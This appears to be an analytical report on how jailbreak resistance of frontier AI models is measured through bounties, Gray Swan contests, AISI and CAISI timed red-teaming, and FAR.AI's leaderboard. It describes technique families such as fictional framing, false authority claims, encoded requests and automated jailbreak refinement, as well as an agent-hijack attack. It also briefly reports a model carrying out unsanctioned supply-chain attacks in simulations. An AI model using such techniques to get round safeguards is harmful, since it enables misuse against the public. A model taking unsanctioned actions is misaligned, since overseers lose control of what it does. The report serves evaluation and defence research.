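| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

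OpenAI's first bio bug bounty was for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a prize for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. The GPT-5.5 programme no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still reward partial success.

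OpenAI concentrates on universal attacks for much the same reason as Anthropic. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to slow an attacker who needs help at many stages, and worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence.

OpenAI appears to have published no outcome for any of the four programmes. All participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which in the first three covered every prompt, reply, finding and message. The changes in terms could fit either success or failure by the attackers. OpenAI may have cut the list to five questions because nobody could answer ten, or because five were enough to show a real weakness. It doubled the reward in July 2026, when it turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It may have done so to attract better attackers after a contest with few findings,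 or to keep attackers interested after one with many.

OpenAI has a separate safety bounty for other risks, including prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak data or do something harmful. An attack has to work at least half the time to qualify, which is reasonable for an attack that needs to succeed only once against each victim but would be a low standard for a universal jailbreak.

### Contests across many models

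The security company Gray Swan runs open contests in which people attack many developers' models at once. In 2025 it held one with the UK AI Security Institute that targeted AI agents. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks meant to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 of the attacks worked, about 3%. The organisers then tried some of the strongest attacks on 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly all of these models broke their rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts, and that robustness had little relation to a model's size or capability.

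If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of breaking a model at least once within 100 attempts. But the contest's attacks were mostly prompt injections against agents with ordinary business tasks, so the results don't measure how easily someone could extract a range of answers about weapons.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company has run 19 challenges since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model.

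If the testers had divided their messages equally among the models, a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 660 breaks of the most resistant one, where a break is one success against one target. The rate is useful for comparing models that faced the same testers, but it can't show whether anyone found a jailbreak that works across a whole domain.

### How much an empty record proves

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT). A 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that brings this chance down to 5%:

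λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Testing for 3,000 hours without a success gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If testers were finding them more often than that, finding none would have been very unlikely. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. With the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is one per 1,575 hours. For the 1,736 hours spent on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, it is one per 580 hours, a weaker guarantee than the prototype's. The bound depends only on the amount of testing, so a better defence with less testing will have a worse bound.

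So the results of the first programme and the February demonstration are also less different than they look. The 339 skilled participants in the demonstration found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour programme would find none 44% of the time. The prototype may well have been harder to break, since it refused far more requests, but the two results alone are weak evidence of that.

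The same problem affects comparisons between the later systems. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks of the older design in 695,000 attempts. If the final system had been equally vulnerable, its 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.1 on average, and none 32% of the time. High-risk vulnerabilities are more common and so more informative. The three newer systems had eight in 993,000 attempts combined, while the older one had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally robust, a gap at least that favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, which is fair evidence of an improvement. The data are not enough to rank the newer systems, though. The final one had one high-risk vulnerability and the two-stage cascade had five, but if they were equally robust, a difference at least that large in the final system's favour would occur by chance about half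 the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest discovery of a vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest in any of the others. But only one was found in the final system, and the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend on how much testing each system received, so their main measure is vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

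### When hours are not interchangeable

The bound of one per 1,000 hours assumes that a tester's first hour is as likely to produce a jailbreak as the fiftieth. That seems not to have held in the demonstration, where nobody finished in the first five days and four people finished in the last two. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Counting only the five days after Anthropic announced the prizes raises it to (2/5)⁴, or 2.6%. The finishers had to pass eight levels and presumably learned about the classifiers as they went.

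If a successful attack takes many hours, the time each person spends matters as much as the total. The first programme's 3,000 hours average about 16 for each of the 183 active participants, or 26 using the mean estimate of total hours. The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many participants in the first programme may have stopped before they had a serious chance. Thirty people working 100 hours each would also have totalled 3,000 hours, but would have tested the prototype much more severely.

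The calculation also assumes that the testers are interchangeable. If only nine of the 183 had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, and each spent 16 hours trying, only those 144 hours would count as evidence. The bound would then be one jailbreak per 48 hours of skilled work, so the failure to find one would be consistent with a defence that an expert could break in little more than a working week.

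Counting people instead of hours avoids the assumption of a constant rate. If none of 183 people succeed, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/183), or 1.6%. This still assumes that future attackers resemble the testers and spend about as long. In the demonstration, one of the 339 people who passed a level, or 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak, which is below that bound. Even 0.3% could be too high for a public chatbot, because one successful attacker can share the method with everyone.

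### Who takes part, and on what terms

Skill is very uneven in these contests. Three quarters of the people in Gray Swan's November contest never broke a model, and 97.6% of those who tried Anthropic's demonstration never passed a level. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a few exceptional people enter. The experts who broke the two-stage cascade outside the bounty had automated tools, which most contestants may have lacked. Anthropic also tested applicants to its first programme for ethical judgement, which makes sense when granting early access but excludes the people whose behaviour the safeguards are meant to prevent.

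The prizes may not attract the best attackers, because a professional security researcher can probably earn more elsewhere. At one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 prize is worth an average of $15 an hour. Anthropic's payments averaged about $20 an hour in the first programme, using the mean estimate of hours, and $15 in the demonstration, where four entrants got all the money. People also enter for the challenge and for recognition. Anthropic named the winners of its demonstration, but OpenAI's confidentiality terms remove much of the recognition, so its programmes have to rely more on money.

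Test conditions can favour attackers or defenders. Testers in Anthropic's programmes got feedback on their answers and could fail hundreds of times without the consequences an ordinary customer might face. However, the programmes last weeks or months and use preset questions in a chat, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, while a determined attacker can wait for a new model, a new product or a fault in the software. Participants in Gray Swan's contests don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't concentrate on a famous name or use what they know about a particular developer's weaknesses.

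Secrecy has the largest effect on the public record. If every programme had a 44% chance of finding nothing and developers announced only those programmes, readers would see only successful defences even though more than half the systems had been jailbroken. Anthropic has also published failures, including five universal jailbreaks from its bounties and one from the demonstration. OpenAI's bounties can't yet contribute to such a record. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. The non-disclosure agreement would prevent any bounty participant who found otherwise from saying so.

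## Timed attacks by government experts

A government institute can have the same few specialists attack one product after another with the developers' cooperation, whereas in a bounty, many strangers attack one system and most stop after a few hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing frontier models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the end of 2025, though it does not publish how many of those studies covered safeguards. AISI reports some results as the time taken to jailbreak a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also attacks safeguards, but the developers' accounts of its work do not include how many hours the attacks took.

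### How AISI attacks a system

According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and help leading developers strengthen their systems. Because the tests are meant to help developers, most run in cycles in which the experts find a jailbreak, the developer changes the safeguards, and the experts try again.

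Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from both institutes attacked the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them several versions of its systems, from a model with no protection to one with every safeguard, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. The unprotected version also showed what a full answer looked like, which helped them grade the answers they extracted. Anthropic also shared design documents, a list of known weaknesses, the exact requests it prohibits and its classifiers' scores for their messages. At the busiest times, the two sides were in touch every day.

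Feedback of this kind can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which lets through one in ten of the disguises an attacker might try. An outsider who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average, because a single attempt must get past all three layers. A tester who can see which layer stopped each attempt can solve them one at a time, in about 30 attempts, provided that the three solutions still work when combined. Real layers are harder to separate, but the example shows why a time measured with this access can't be read as the time an ordinary customer would need.

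The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used two standards for a successful attack. For its best-known comparison, it timed how long an expert took to find a universal attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. For its comparisons between domains, developers and kinds of access, it set a stricter standard, requiring accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. Times from the two groups therefore measure slightly different things.

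### Ten minutes and seven hours

In the best-known comparison, published in December 2025, AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier system. Finding a universal jailbreak for the later one took over seven hours of expert effort and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

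The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42, as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. "Generations" suggests successive models in one line, but AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made them. If two companies did, some of the difference could reflect their priorities at the time rather than a change over six months.

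Two measurements also cannot establish a rate of change, because curves of almost any shape fit both. A 42-fold increase in six months is a doubling about every five weeks. If that had continued, a system released six months after the second one would have taken about 290 hours to break. AISI has never claimed such a trend, and it cannot be checked, because none of the times that developers have since published for AISI's work concerns biology.

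The two times measure different kinds of work, because the expert looked for a known attack that still worked on the earlier system but had to invent one for the later system. A developer that blocks every published jailbreak might therefore raise the measured time from minutes to hours without making new jailbreaks any harder to find. If someone then published the new attack and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker could break the later system in minutes.

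Each figure comes from a single search, so luck matters too. If search times varied as much as the waiting times between random events, the chance that one search would take at least r times as long as another on an equally well-defended system would be 1/(1 + r). For a factor of 42, that is 2.3%, or 4.7% counting gaps in either direction. Real search times probably vary less, since every search requires time to learn how the safeguards behave. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100.

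AISI attributes the progress to layers of defense that several companies added in this period, including new kinds of refusal training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

Seven hours is still less than one working day, so it would not stop a well-organised group that could hire someone as skilled as AISI's experts, although the group would also have to avoid a ban. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can give governments and defenders time to prepare before others build equally capable models without good protection. This period is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. Others will eventually build such models because developing a model with a given capability gets cheaper over time.

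### Every system has fallen, at very different speeds

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested up to December 2025. This is strong evidence that universal jailbreaks exist for all current systems, but only weak evidence of how much effort it takes to find them, because experts who can keep searching until they succeed will tend to find one in every system, whether each search takes minutes or months.

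The times vary widely. In the talk in which he called hours a rough metric, Davies compared one model's resistance in two domains, and then two developers' recent models in one domain:

| What differed | Weaker case | Stronger case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Developer, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
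| Access | Open weights | Closed system | 15 |

The ratio for access comes from the summary published with the talk. The other two are simple divisions.

The difference between domains is the best controlled of these results, because the model and the attackers stayed the same. One reason for the gap is that developers have concentrated on biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests that domains with few harmless uses are easier to defend, since a strict filter there inconveniences fewer people. Protection can be uneven even within a defended domain, and the institute's experts sometimes got answers to malicious requests without any jailbreak.

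This 30-fold difference within one model is almost as large as the 42-fold difference between the two systems released six months apart. Comparing the earlier system's biological safeguards with the later system's safeguards against other harmful requests might show no progress. The institute notes that progress in its own data can look rapid or very slight, depending on which systems and domains a tester chooses.

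The tenfold difference between developers is less certain. Under the same assumption about erratic searches, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the two models were equally hard to break. But the institute reports a similar pattern across its latest tests, in which basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes most of this variation to how much companies spend on building and testing defences, and to which of their products get the best ones. It found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more resistant.

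Any user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the time it takes to jailbreak one is closer to a measure of routine engineering. The institute found that attacks on such models took about as long as attacks on weakly defended closed systems. A closed model with few safeguards may therefore be little better protected than one whose parameters are public, at least against experts, though its developer can still ban users and fix weaknesses later. Letting customers fine-tune a closed model, or offering an interface that omits some of its safeguards, can also create weaknesses that are hard to repair.

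Researchers have tried to protect open-weight models by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the models never learn what an attacker wants to extract. The institute describes the early evidence as promising but does not yet know how precisely the method works in practice.

### Two collaborations without a clock

AISI's work on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 began in May 2025 and continued through both launches that summer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't report how many hours the experts spent, but it does describe their access. They had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts and let the experts disable other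 safeguards one at a time.

The government experts filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks of the monitors, which the experts had found by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI used these to train and measure better monitors. Others described faults in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful content get in or out without triggering moderation, however good the classifiers were. A similar deployment fault had produced an apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first bounty, which suggests that testing the finished product matters as much as testing its filters.

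By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Universal attacks still existed, but finding them required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation warnings. With banning switched on, OpenAI would probably have noticed and eventually removed an attacker who did the same. The time needed to find an attack would not reflect this improvement, since a seven-hour attack that triggers 500 warnings is much harder to carry out in practice than one that triggers five.

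The two institutes also found several universal jailbreaks when they tested Anthropic's classifiers. False annotations in a prompt could get past an early classifier, and encoded or fragmented requests also evaded detection. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak, which encoded whole harmful exchanges, prompted the company to redesign the architecture of its safeguards. The redesign probably led to the exchange classifier.

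The government testers also built an automated system that takes a weak jailbreak and improves it step by step. They used it to produce an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025. Such tools make it harder to measure how long an attack takes. If a team spends 500 hours building a tool that then breaks ten systems in five hours each, the time per system is five hours, or 55 if building the tool is included. The five-hour figure matters to a defender once attackers have the tool, and the 55-hour figure matters while they still have to build it. AISI's published times cover the effort spent on each target and do not appear to include the earlier research that made its experts so quick.

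In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT agent and found two security flaws that seemed harmless by themselves because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack was not a universal jailbreak, because it targeted the user and did not extract forbidden knowledge, but it did defeat several AI-based protections.

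### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak produced forbidden content in response to every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in tests where the model worked as an agent over many turns.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. GPT-5.5 therefore launched without independent confirmation that the changes had worked. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers. That shows the company had fixed those particular attacks, but a retest by an expert who had already beaten the system in six hours would have been better evidence that the changes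 worked.

GPT-5.5's safeguards held up better in biological testing. Persistent experts could make the model itself fail, but the monitor identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the verified ones. OpenAI does not report how many hours the experts spent. CAISI also tested the model, but to measure its abilities. When the launch version refused a request, CAISI's experts switched to a version with fewer refusals, so their work doesn't show how long they would have needed to get past the safeguards.

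AISI and OpenAI ran several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 before its launch in July 2026. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Its experts could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have any of this information.

Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it, with little apparent loss of skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns. If a jailbreak works on 90% of turns, the chance of getting through 100 turns without a block is about 0.003%, compared with 37% if it works on 99% of turns. An agent can often recover from a blocked step, which makes the requirement less strict,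 but a jailbreak still has to be very reliable to support long tasks.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. How much these fixes slow the search for another jailbreak depends on how many jailbreaks the system has. If all are equally easy to find, fixing three out of 100 raises the expected time to find another by about 3%, while fixing three out of four quadruples it. AISI's successes in every round suggest that there were many, but OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or the time each one took, so it is unclear whether the later rounds were slower.

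Four private companies attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and could also read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch but does not say how many there were. Its account of AISI's work is more informative, and it is more credible because publishing it could only have made the company's safeguards look weaker.

### Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and newer models

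Less evidence is public after July 2026. In its announcement about redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not report how many hours CAISI spent, what access it had or how many jailbreaks it found. The assessment also comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI, so it is hard to compare with AISI's times.

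An automated red-team study of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, seems to conflict with CAISI's result. It concludes that even the best frontier models can be broken reliably under sustained pressure. Both could be right, because the study covered ten categories of harm, while CAISI was probably testing Anthropic's strongest defences. Franco counted successes on individual requests and did not time a search for a universal jailbreak, so the study does not show how many hours it would take to find one.

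OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model at its Critical level of cyber capability. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak it and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. This may not be a sharp improvement on GPT-5.6, because the criteria and the testers' access both seem to have changed. For GPT-5.6, getting forbidden output on several examples counted as an initial finding. For Astra's cyber safeguards, OpenAI first screened each jailbreak on a small set of exploit-writing tasks, then used the full benchmark to measure how much skill the model kept. A jailbreak that only got the model to discuss forbidden subjects might not have counted. Testers learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI does not mention giving them the monitor's reasoning this time.

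OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models no longer produced working exploits. OpenAI also tested the model without its monitors on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. On high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. Attackers had built the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol's score is lower than it would be in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, so the improvement is unlikely to come purely from memorisation. These tests did not measure how long an expert would need to invent an attack on Astra.

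SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested how Astra's safeguards sort requests when no one is trying to jailbreak them:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got an answer fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of harmless requests that Astra refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio counted vague answers as refusals if a panel of models judged that they didn't really address the question. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in how dangerous they were.

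OpenAI names no government institute among those that tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks. AISI did test the model for other purposes, including alignment. It reported on 28 September 2026 that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's last red-team post about jailbreaks, published on its website in February 2026, introduces its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The six later posts, up to 23 November, cover sabotage, cheating, other unwanted behaviour by models and the monitors meant to catch it. None of their titles concerns jailbreaks of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other new model.

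GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, use the same safeguards that the company described for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. AISI's rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 are therefore the best outside evidence about the new models' safeguards. However, OpenAI has since worked on the jailbreaks that AISI found, and the new models refuse far more of the fixed jailbreak prompts than their predecessors did.

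### Which results can be compared

This table brings together the timed results and the outside tests that came without times.

| Date | System | Domain | Expert time | Testers and their access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2025 | Unnamed system, released 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak with a public attack |
| Published December 2025 | Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak with a new attack |
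| Published December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak |
| Published December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak |
| Published December 2025 | Recent models from two developers | Biological | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak of each |
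| May to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Biological | Not published | AISI; monitor's reasoning, fewer protections, no bans | Over a dozen vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks of the monitors |
| 2025 | Classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Those the classifiers cover | Not published | AISI and CAISI; prototypes, internal documents, classifier scores | Several universal jailbreaks, one of which led to a redesign |
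| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | AISI; access not published | Universal jailbreak; final fix unverified |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | AISI; monitor's reasoning, policy wording, classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round; reported ones mitigated |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not published | Not published | CAISI; access not published | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |
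| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mainly cyber | Not published | Four private organisations; feedback on blocking decisions | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The two times for one model in different domains are the safest to compare, because only the requests changed. The times for two developers' models come next, followed by those for the two systems released six months apart, because public knowledge had also changed between those releases. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the unnamed system don't show that nothing improved, because the first figure is for cyber and the second is for biology, which AISI regards as one of the most heavily defended domains. The six hours might be the more impressive result, because cyber has so many legitimate uses.

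AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 less than three months apart. OpenAI had made the safeguards much stricter for the newer model, but AISI's experts still broke them, often within hours. The stricter safeguards may have blocked more ordinary misuse without slowing experts down, the experts may have used what they learned from GPT-5.5, or being able to see inside the monitor may have offset the stronger defence. The published record isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because OpenAI does not publish what access AISI had to GPT-5.5, and "within hours" could mean two or twenty.

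## The same attacks run against several developers' models

AISI's times are a poor basis for ranking developers because its experts attacked different systems on different dates and with different kinds of access. Running the same set of attacks against every model removes most of those differences. FAR.AI did this in the summer of 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, and Gray Swan does it for each new release in its Frontier Hazard Tracker.

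### FAR.AI's search

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a missing passage in a fictional document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a false claim of authority. A further 17 change its form, and the other six are follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team rewrote them because developers tend to patch any prompt that circulates widely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

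The 360 requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half openly state a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, and with ten tries at each request, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and xAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. The remaining combinations then had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. An attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so the early stages should have discarded few real universal jailbreaks.

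| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the red teamer's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red teamer's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The red teamer had not tuned the combinations to a particular model, and Timm and colleagues think that tuning could reveal more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls its headline cost figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. It warns that an expert who learns from what works can probably find far more jailbreaks.

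FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many share techniques, so they probably exploit far fewer separate weaknesses.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that known techniques, fixed in advance, no longer work on them, even in combination. Specialists may still succeed, as AISI did against GPT-5.6.

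### What a jailbreak costs to find

Timm and colleagues calculated FAR.AI's headline prices by dividing what they spent on queries to a model during the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The price was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber requests alone, it was $24 for Grok 4.5.

In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. These results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain.

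An average of this kind treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten weaknesses, and a real attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for a careful attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each combination on eight requests and runs a full test of 103 only on those that succeed on at least four. (It takes about 103 attempts to distinguish reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time.) The expected cost is

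cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (n / W) · r

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, n is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques and grows as they share more.

Suppose an attempt costs five cents, one combination in ten passes the screen, and 20 in 1,000 pass both tests. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tries about 50 combinations, for a total of 875 attempts, or about $44. If the successes are mostly variants of one idea and r is 2, the cost is about $88.

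By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. Skipping the screen would make the search roughly five to eleven times as expensive. Grok 4.5 looked weakest in cyber under the first estimate, at $24, but under the second, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which it failed. This may be because many of its cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached the threshold, either of which would raise the second estimate.

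When the search found nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to about 3, the same 95% bound that applies to an unclaimed bounty. With 1,000 combinations, the attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, which would cost more than $14,200.

This is the source of the "over $14,000" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is a lower bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly one combination in 333 worked, 3% of attackers would find one within their first ten tries. The true average could also be millions of dollars, or no such jailbreak may exist among these techniques. The lower bound is the same $14,200 for the biology safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not show which of the four models has the strongest biology safeguards.

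The $58 and $14,200 figures also come from different methods. When the second method is used for all three models, finding a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol still costs at least 139 times as much as finding one for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, and at least 69 times as much in cyber.

### Why the weaker models held in biology

The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. A likely reason shows up in how often each provider's system blocked the plain requests, with no jailbreak, before the model began to answer. This table sets those rates beside the second estimate of cost:

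| Model | Biology: blocked | Biology: cost | Chemistry: blocked | Chemistry: cost | Cyber: blocked | Cyber: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Over $14,200 | 100% | Over $14,200 | 100% | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | Over $14,200 | 1% | Over $14,200 | 88% | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Over $14,200 | 1% | $307 | 0% | $581 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | Over $14,200 | 39% | $102 | 0% | $206 |

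Google and xAI seem to have put strong filters in front of their models for biology and left most other requests to the models themselves. Later defenses can also work. OpenAI's system let nearly all the plain chemistry requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no combination of attacks was universal, so the model's refusal training or the system's checks on the answers must have stopped them.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explained the pattern in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to mature. Biology also has a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless questions than chemistry does. International conventions already name the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with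 ordinary industry.

The graders may have exaggerated biology's lead in jailbreak resistance, because they missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the sample that people checked. If they missed a third of the successes for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Their errors can't be that uniform, since the same graders counted ten universal biology jailbreaks by the red teamer against the older Grok 4.3. They may still have missed some biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

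The zero results for Anthropic and OpenAI are better supported. Human reviewers read 200 randomly chosen replies to jailbreak attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, counted no successful jailbreaks.

Nobody checked whether the extracted answers were correct. Gleave described ETH Zurich research in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and later Anthropic research in which newer models lost almost no accuracy. He advises developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

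### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, together with the leaderboard. It asks developers to protect their models well enough that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, reliably gets working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. All the techniques are static, and other companies already use the necessary defences in their products, so a developer can meet the standard without inventing new defences.

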